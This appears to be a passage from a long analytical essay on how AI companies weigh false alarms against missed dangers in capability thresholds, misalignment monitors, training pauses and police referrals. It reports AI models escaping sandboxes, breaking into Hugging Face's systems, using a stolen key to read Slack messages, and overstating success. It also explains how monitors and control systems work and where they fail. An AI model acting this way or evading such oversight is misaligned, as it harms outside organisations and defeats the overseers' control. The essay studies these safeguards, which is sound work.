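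Deciding that the model needed stronger safeguards would have been far more disruptive for Anthropic if those safeguards hadn't been ready, because it would have had to find interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model. A company therefore has more incentive to judge a model safe when its stronger safeguards aren't ready.

### OpenAI's ratings of Astra

OpenAI has also acted on uncertain evidence in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), it conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make weapons, but considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were enough. A month later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm.

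It made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after four tests of laboratory skills.

| Skill tested | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
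| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on what the model can do. On the test of hands-on knowledge, this turned a failure into a pass. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and on another 16 it refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own tests of Astra, leaves refused questions out of the score. Astra would also have passed by that method, with 38 out of 44, or 86%, so the pass doesn't depend on assuming that Astra knew every answer it withheld.

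Astra failed the test on published protocols even with refusals counted as correct. If that skill were essential for a helper, this failure alone would clear the model. OpenAI instead weighed the tests together. Astra scored above the cutoffs on the other three, so OpenAI rated it High as a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. This is cautious, but it also means that OpenAI doesn't trust any one of these tests to rule out danger.

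At the next level, Critical, OpenAI did rely on failed tests. This level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests of biological design. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI acknowledged that their cutoffs were difficult to choose. It based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a test of which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, the cutoff was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. With a gap that large, a slightly wrong cutoff wouldn't change the result, but the result could still be misleading if the test measured the wrong skill.

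On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Less than a month later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

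One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. But on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead, so the test was partly measuring memory. OpenAI therefore wrote a version using flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Its experts also had Astra attack real software, supervising for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official version. It took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

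Even this left room for judgement, since the definition requires success against *many* hardened systems. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's framework treats test results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, so OpenAI could discount Astra's failures in Irregular's tests more easily than its successes in OpenAI's own tests. The evidence was still much stronger than anything behind the High rating in biology.

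Like the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the August announcement escalated a case without deciding it. Escalating a model takes far more resources than escalating a conversation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring Astra whenever it used tools and pausing many workloads until they met stricter security rules. It puts the extra computing at about 20% of the computing being monitored. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, the extra computing and the pauses would have been the consequences of a false positive.

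### What a later trial can say about a precaution

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first precautionary decisions in biology around mid-2025, so the trial could be read as evidence that those decisions were false positives.

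It doesn't, mainly because so few people finished: four out of 77 in one group and five out of 76 in the other. Even if AI had doubled the chance of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times in four. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

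The result should still lower estimates of the danger a little. Someone might have thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled novices' success and an 80% chance that it made no difference. After learning only that the trial found no significant effect, they should lower the 20% to about 16%. That remains well above 5%, the point at which a company should act if it considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

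Anthropic's trial and this laboratory trial also measured different things. A model could greatly improve a written plan without helping anyone handle cells, and an attacker would need both a good plan and laboratory skill. The laboratory trial measured the effect on ordinary novices, but the risk of a pandemic may depend on a few unusually able and persistent people. Its results for models from mid-2025 also do not apply to Astra.

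If Opus 4 proved harmless, that wouldn't show that Anthropic had been wrong to add stronger safeguards. A company that adds safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5% should expect most borderline models to turn out harmless. Outsiders would need to know the outcomes of many such decisions to judge the standard, and developers have made few. The safeguards also make the outcomes harder to interpret, because if nobody uses a model in an attack, the model may have been harmless or the classifiers may have worked.

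### When the alarm may come too late

The main worry in AI research has been false negatives, unlike in biology, where critics of precaution worry about false positives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

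METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

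Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The two accounts are compatible. METR measured well-specified tasks, which may improve faster than other abilities, while the threshold refers to capabilities as a whole. But if overall progress had already doubled by August, the August report was a false negative and the alarm came about three months late. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Including expected progress in the threshold makes false negatives less likely, because Anthropic can act before the evidence is available. It also let the company declare the threshold met without conceding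 that its August report had been wrong.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model such delays formally in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. In their model, testers try to estimate a danger that changes over time. The testers' estimates can be biased, or they can be late to notice that an AI model has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues attribute both problems to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers.

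A simplified calculation shows how bias and lag combine. Suppose a capability grows steadily, and regular tests always underestimate it by the same amount. Then:

average delay = underestimate / monthly growth + half the interval between tests

If the capability grows by 5 points a month, the tests underestimate it by 10 points and the company tests every four months, the average delay is four months, two from the underestimate and two from the wait between tests. By then the capability is 20 points past the threshold. If growth doubles to 10 points a month, the delay falls to three months, but the capability is 30 points past the threshold when the company notices. A developer whose progress is speeding up therefore has to test more often or lower its cutoff to keep the same safety margin. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, with separate analyses for models that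 are significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

Sudden jumps in capability are harder still to catch. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

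The wording of this threshold affects the result as much as the tests do. In 2025 the corresponding threshold covered models that gave substantial help to a state's weapons programme, for example by speeding up its existing work. A model that doubled a team's speed without replacing its specialist could have counted then, but might not now. Anthropic changed the definition again in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. After a false negative, a model would still have safeguards, because Anthropic already treats models such as Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Crossing the higher threshold would mainly extend those safeguards to more kinds of request.

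### How the policies word the standard of proof

| Policy | Basis for deciding that a model has reached a threshold | What the company does if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It can't show that the model is far enough below | Treats the model as having passed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It determines that the model has the ability or, for AI research, observes or expects a doubling of progress | No general rule in the main text |
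| OpenAI, April 2025 | Senior staff weigh test results and other evidence | Can order more tests |

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rule-out standard. In its current policy, the company says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that, once a model has crossed one, neither users nor people who steal the model will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer still has the burden of proof, but can now meet it by citing its safeguards as well as the model's limits. Anthropic also recommends this standard to the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard for the lower biology threshold, but doesn't promise to follow all of its industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

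In May 2026, OpenAI still called its framework the foundation of its approach. In it, OpenAI aims for tests with both high precision and high recall, but doesn't specify which matters more when it can't have both. If no test result reaches its cutoff, the reviewers may conclude that the model is below the threshold. Staff must start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross the threshold, but the framework doesn't tell them to treat every uncertain case as dangerous. OpenAI has treated uncertain cases as dangerous in both biology and cybersecurity, but because this practice has been stricter than the written policy, the company could become less cautious without changing the policy.

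Neither company states how sure it must be that a model is safe before it decides against stronger safeguards. A "strong argument" for safety could mean 90% confidence or 99.9%. A company that requires 90% is implicitly treating a missed danger as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and one that requires 99.9% is treating it as 999 times as bad. Any published figure would be rough, but it would let outsiders check whether a company applies the same standard when stronger safeguards are easy to add as when they would delay its next model.

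OpenAI plans to revise its framework. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries already use. Whoever wanted to continue a run would then have to show that it was safe.

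## Stopping an AI agent or a training run

OpenAI's proposed safety cases would determine whether a training run may continue before it continues. Companies also have to decide when to stop work already under way. A monitor may automatically stop a single task if an AI agent seems to be doing something its user didn't ask for. On a much larger scale, managers may pause training or postpone a release if they doubt their safeguards are good enough for the model.

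For both an AI agent and a training run, a false positive means stopping it when continuing would have done no serious harm, and a false negative means letting it continue when doing so causes serious harm.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one task | The user's time, and sometimes all the work so far | Deleted data, leaked secrets or a break-in at another organisation |
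| Pausing training or a release | Days or weeks of lost research and sales, and later benefits for users | A model that attacks outsiders during training, or reaches the public before its safeguards are ready |

### What happens when Astra's monitor fires

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI added a monitor for misalignment, which here means the agent acting outside its user's intentions. According to OpenAI's system card, the monitor reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). It looks for signs of misalignment, such as moving sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes nobody requested. It can pause or end the conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem.

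The user's next options depend on the product. The API in the table is the programming interface developers use to build Astra into their own software.

| Where Astra is running | What happens when the monitor fires |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, or the coding agent Codex | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review it and resume |
| Responses API, if the system can link the requests in a conversation | The task stops for good |
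| Responses API, if it can't link them | The developer can receive an alert, but the task continues |
| Chat Completions API | This monitor doesn't run |

OpenAI left out one interface because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. Developers whose task has stopped get little help recovering it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* suggests that developers build a page for reviewing what the agent did. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to store may not get a detailed explanation of the stop, which makes it harder for them to tell a false positive from a real problem.

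The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold up each action for approval. This keeps the agent fast, but a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, and says that a flag doesn't prove that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, work with no obvious connection to security, and long-running agent tasks. Long tasks are more likely to be stopped by mistake because the monitor has more chances to be wrong, and they usually have more work to lose. If the monitor wrongly triggered a stop on one harmless step in 2,000, independently each time, the chance of a false stop would be 0.5% for a ten-step task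 and 39% for a 1,000-step task.

### The same stop at different prices

A false stop does far less harm if the user can resume. Suppose an unauthorised deletion would destroy 100 hours of a user's work. If a false stop in Codex takes five minutes to review, missing the deletion is 1,200 times as bad, and the monitor should fire when the probability of danger is above about 0.08%. If the same stop in the API destroys four hours of work, missing the deletion is only 25 times as bad, and the cutoff should be about 4%. OpenAI calls its thresholds "conservative", which in context means that the monitor fires readily, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they differ between products.

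A late stop prevents less damage. If half the damage is usually done before the monitor fires, a correct stop in the API example saves 50 hours instead of 100. The ratio falls to 12.5 and the best cutoff rises to about 7%. A slower monitor should therefore interrupt people less often.

In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI decides when to interrupt, but the user often decides whether to continue. This works well when the agent is about to delete the user's own files, because the user bears the harm from either error. It works much less well when the agent is about to break into another company's systems, because that company has no say. The system card says users can't resume some conversations, but doesn't explain whether OpenAI chooses these based on who might be harmed.

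### What OpenAI has published about the monitor's errors

OpenAI's system card gives no alert rate, precision or recall for the monitor on customers' use of Astra. The nearest figures come from a simulation in which OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn using simulated tools, and ran its monitor on the results.

| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
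|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, for example overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3, behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | none | none |

A monitor that stopped every Astra task flagged at severity 3 would have interrupted about one task in 1,600. If it had also stopped tasks flagged at severities 1 and 2, it would have interrupted about one in seven, more than 200 times as many. OpenAI warns that the results aren't a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

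The card also doesn't report how many of Astra's 34 flags at severity 3 were correct. In one example, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI counts this as misaligned because the user hadn't clearly allowed it, but some engineers might have been happy for Astra to do it. As with the pathologists' borderline slides, whoever labels these cases needs a policy on doubtful ones. OpenAI reports that every severity 4 flag so far has been a false positive, except in synthetic tests. Those false positives could still be acceptable for detecting something so rare and serious, but the card doesn't give the number of flags.

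An earlier monitor, for coding agents inside OpenAI, raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of runs, or at most about one in 20,000, according to Blockchain News. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported independently. This is only weak evidence of high recall, because employees are most likely to report conspicuous cases, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed problems in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK.

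Recall is easier to measure when researchers tell a model to misbehave, because they know what the monitor should find. In such tests of Astra, a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack on a planted target. But the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of Astra's deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. A recall figure would therefore mean little without a description of the misbehaviour tested. The evaluator METR also reported in October 2026, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that outside testers had found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

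OpenAI found that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect from its chain of thought than its predecessor's. It pledged that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't state the limit or which measurement it applies to. Because OpenAI released Astra, the limit presumably allows for at least as much decline as Astra showed. A strict limit might hold back a well-behaved model because its reasoning is hard to read, while a loose one might allow the release of a model whose misbehaviour nobody can detect. Until OpenAI publishes a number, outsiders can't tell which of these errors it is more willing to risk.

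### Why frequent false stops weaken a monitor

People who see many false alarms respond to fewer of the real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave volunteers a task interrupted by alarms and varied the share that were real. Most volunteers answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real.

If users of an AI agent behave the same way, a more sensitive monitor can prevent less harm than a less sensitive one. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions and half of its alarms are real. Users who take half the alarms seriously will stop 40% of the dangerous actions. If the company lowers the cutoff, the monitor may catch 95%, but perhaps only a fifth of its alarms will be real. Users who take a fifth of them seriously will stop 19%. The ROC curve doesn't show this loss because it doesn't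 include how users respond to alarms.

People can also loosen or turn off a trigger that annoys them, as the US aviation regulator did when it had airlines shut off their distracting collision-warning devices. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asks for approval before doing certain things outside it. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that when these requests come too often, some users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others approve commands without understanding them, partly out of fatigue, or write rules that allow far too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

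OpenAI responded with Auto-review, in which a second model decides on some of these requests so that Codex asks the user less often. The second model blocks commands it judges unsafe before they run. This lets the user focus on the cases that need their attention, but the second model makes errors, and the user may never learn that it approved something dangerous.

It helps to keep a task paused by default until somebody resumes it, because a user who ignores the alarm then does no harm. But a tired user can still click "resume" without reading the warning, and a developer can replace a cautious product with one that never interrupts. A company that counts only its monitor's errors will overlook the dangers that people let through because of earlier false alarms.

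### From the Hugging Face incident to a halt within 35 seconds

The pauses in OpenAI's training began with a serious false negative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an unreleased model escaping its sandbox; Astra wasn't involved.

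OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it then applied to customers would have prevented the incident. It had monitored its internal coding agents and many training runs, but it acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and even the best cutoff has no effect on an unmonitored run.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

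The August announcement included a rule for future alarms. Monitors look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that these teams must pause the run immediately if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's own wording, that the teams are "expected to" pause, is slightly weaker.

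OpenAI requires staff to be "conclusively" sure by a deadline that an alarm is false, but it doesn't specify how certain that is as a percentage. It also doesn't explain who decides if the research team wants to continue and the security team doesn't.

A company should need much less evidence to start a pause than to prolong one. Suppose a model's escape would be as bad as losing 100,000 hours of training. Pausing for an hour is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.001%, but pausing for two weeks is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 0.3%. Staff can use the first hour to find out whether the chance is above 0.3%.

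Ending a pause therefore requires its own threshold. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it didn't publish a level of risk that the run had to stay below. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models.

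OpenAI then moved this work into environments with no live internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from late October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Engineers can repair weaknesses found in a test before a model in training uses them, but finding them also shows how hard it is to be sure that a restarted run is safe.

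OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, connected to all research jobs in which models produce output, that can now halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer. Under the August rule, staff had up to an hour to act. That is much shorter than the 12 hours Astra needed to take over an operating system in OpenAI's tests, but long enough for an agent to delete a database.

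Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. A crash will therefore interrupt harmless research, but OpenAI apparently prefers that to running models it can't stop. By November, OpenAI had also automated some decisions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a training job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which is the kind of event that led to September's pause.

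### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In August Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests.

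In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

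The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In its model, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. If that is right, the delay gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare.

The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix weaknesses that would otherwise be present when training starts, a benefit that the forecast of two to three days doesn't measure. The forecast also suggests that a false positive would do society little harm, because the useful capabilities that tend to arrive alongside the dangerous ones would probably not come much later either. Anthropic itself could lose more if customers moved to a competitor.

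A delay that wasn't prompted by an incident is hard to judge afterwards. When OpenAI paused in September, it knew that a model had reached the internet and could investigate how. Anthropic acted on a general expectation of risk, and if its next model turns out to be safe, the six-week delay may have been unnecessary or may be why the model is safe. But waiting for an incident means accepting at least one false negative, which could be much worse than a break-in at Hugging Face.

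Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day delay before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, regardless of the model's test results. Because the delay applies to every model, Anthropic doesn't have to choose a cutoff. But safe models wait as long as dangerous ones, and the delay helps only if somebody discovers a danger within the 14 days or uses the time to prepare for it.

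### Which pauses followed a written threshold

Most of these decisions rested on judgement. The table compares each pause with the rules that the company is known to have written beforehand.

| Pause | What prompted it | Rule written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs with code or internet tools | The Hugging Face incident | None known |
| OpenAI's two weeks without some reinforcement learning | The incident and early evidence about Astra | None known |
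| Astra workloads that lacked the new safeguards, from August | Astra's possible Critical rating | Partly |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | For the run concerned |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | A wish to improve security and alignment | None known |

The third pause came closest to following a threshold. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had required adequate safeguards during the development of Critical models, even those the company doesn't plan to release. But when OpenAI began pausing Astra workloads, it knew only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework didn't require it to treat every uncertain case as Critical. In September, the 30-minute rule could have required staff to pause the run in which the model gained internet access, but extending the pause to other models for 11 days was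 a further decision.

OpenAI's explanation of the August slowdown also suggests that the company relied on judgement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The blog thezvi quotes Altman as adding, "I think it is a good time to slow down." Neither remark specifies a level of misalignment at which training has to stop. Three weeks before its own delay, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that automates AI research, but that threshold doesn't require a pause.

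Judgement lets a company respond to dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about, and OpenAI used it to stop work even though doing so set the company back considerably. In July it had already withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use after noticing problems. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that staff lost "a well loved system" and that this somewhat slowed the company's own progress.

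When a decision rests on judgement, the same people could decide differently next time, when a competitor is closer or a launch date nearer. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. These people could still ignore a threshold written in advance, but they would have to explain why. They could also revise it after each incident, as OpenAI did when it made internet access an automatic trigger.

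Outsiders usually hear about the pauses companies chose to make, but not about the alarms after which work continued. Five pauses could reflect great caution if there were six serious alarms, but very little caution if there were 500. OpenAI could let outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing how many of its highest-priority alerts staff dismissed within 30 minutes, how many led to a pause, and how many of the dismissed alerts later proved to be real.

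## Telling the police about a user after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When an AI company reports a user to the police, officers may turn up at that person's door, whereas OpenAI's pause in its training runs mostly delayed its own work. A false positive is a report about someone who wasn't going to hurt anyone. A false negative is a failure to report someone who then attacks people, whether staff decided against reporting them or nobody noticed them.

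### The decision in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

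OpenAI's staff may have disagreed about whether to tell the police. According to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, some employees wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, so it has an interest in this version, and O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement. If the account is right, some employees either wanted a lower threshold than their leaders did or thought this user had already passed the existing one.

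Without the shooter's conversations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI misapplied its threshold or correctly applied one that was too high. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general accused the company in September of withholding the conversations from the province. Better reviewers would help only if OpenAI misapplied the threshold, because even perfect reviewers would not have reported the shooter if it was too high. The second explanation is plausible because the threshold used the word "imminent" and the attack came about eight months after the ban.

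OpenAI banned the user on weaker evidence than it required for a police report, which makes sense because a wrongful ban does less harm. But a ban only stops the company's own product from helping with an attack. It doesn't make the person less dangerous, and if it works, the company can no longer see what they are planning. This ban failed because the user had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. The company found that account only after the user was publicly named as the killer.

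### A looser test

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago". Its criteria now allow for the possibility that a user is about to attack without having mentioned a target, a means or a time. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

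OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the route from a conversation to a police report:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. A small share of cases gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health experts if the case is difficult.
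4. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

According to O'Leary's account of the 2025 decision, reviewers had looked for imminent *planning*. They now look for imminent *risk*, which a user can show without describing a plan. Because the risk must still be imminent, the standard, read literally, excludes someone who is seriously thinking about an attack next year, though OpenAI may apply it more broadly.

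The claim that the new criteria would have caught this user is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people making it knew what the user had done. A better test would be to mix the case into a few hundred old ones and have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the new criteria. That would also show how many harmless users they would report to the police, which O'Leary's letter doesn't estimate.

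If OpenAI loosened its criteria before February, it already held the records of a banned account that met the new ones. O'Leary doesn't mention any effort to reread cases that staff had closed under the old test. A company that lowers this threshold should also apply it to closed cases, because a person who was dangerous last year may still be dangerous. Most filters don't need this kind of review, since a request that got through last year has already done whatever harm it was going to do.

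### What each mistake costs

If the harm of a mass shooting is weighed against that of an upsetting police visit, the threshold for telling the police comes out very low, and many angry teenagers might meet it. The threshold for Fable 5 came out very low in the same way, when a pandemic was weighed against a needless fallback.

OpenAI has argued that false positives matter too. According to Edelson, the company told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause young people "distress" when officers arrived unannounced. False positives can also do worse harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and the visit may go badly. Police may arrest someone over words they never meant. Even if nothing else happens, strangers have read a private conversation and passed it to the police.

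The greatest harm may fall on people whom the company never reports. Some users tell a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts that they have told nobody else, and ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million users do this, that news of police reports makes a tenth of them stop, and that one in 20,000 of those who stop would otherwise have got help that prevented their suicide. Five more people would die, and none of them would appear in a count of false positives. An effect this small would be hard to detect but could still offset some of the lives that the reports save. People who are planning an attack may also stop mentioning it to the chatbot, which would lower the system's recall.

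A correct report also saves lives only if the police can act on it. Officers who visit a person months before an attack may find no crime to charge. If they can prevent only one in three of the attacks they are warned about, a missed report does, on average, a third as much harm as an attack. O'Leary mentions both privacy and public safety, but neither her letter nor OpenAI's April post explains how much weight the company gives each.

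### Ten attackers among 100 million users

An invented example shows why OpenAI can't simply send every flag to the police. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 10 of them are planning an attack. An automated system flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 0.01% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people, or about 1,250 false flags for each true one.

Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. Suppose that under strict criteria, which require a stated target, means and time, they report 3 of the 8 attackers and 10 harmless users. Under looser criteria, they report 6 attackers and 100 harmless users.

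| Who is reported to the police | Attackers, of 10 | Harmless users | Harmless users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the system flags | 8 | about 10,000 | about 1,250 |
| Those who meet the looser criteria | 6 | 100 | about 17 |
| Those who meet the strict criteria | 3 | 10 | about 3 |

Review makes police reports practical. It cuts the number of harmless people reported by 99% under the looser criteria, but it also drops a quarter of the attackers the system had flagged. As with Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the second stage can't recover the two attackers the first stage missed. O'Leary's letter includes a promise to reassess the automated thresholds periodically.

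Under the looser criteria, the company reports three more attackers and 90 more harmless users than under the strict ones, or 30 harmless users for each extra attacker. Reporting every flag would add two more attackers and nearly 5,000 harmless users for each of them. A company that chooses the looser criteria therefore treats failing to report an attacker as 30 to 5,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless user. If the police could prevent only a third of the attacks, the company would have to consider an attack 90 to 15,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless user. Those ratios seem low for a mass killing, unless the company gives a lot of weight to the users who stop confiding.

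Reviewing 10,000 cases at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, which a large company can easily staff. But 10,000 harmless people lose some privacy in the review, whether or not anyone calls the police. Reviewers would also see only about one attacker in every 1,250 cases, and people tend to respond to fewer alarms when real ones are rare. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so at the same rates, all the numbers in the table would be several times larger.

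### Anthropic's reports in San Francisco and Florida

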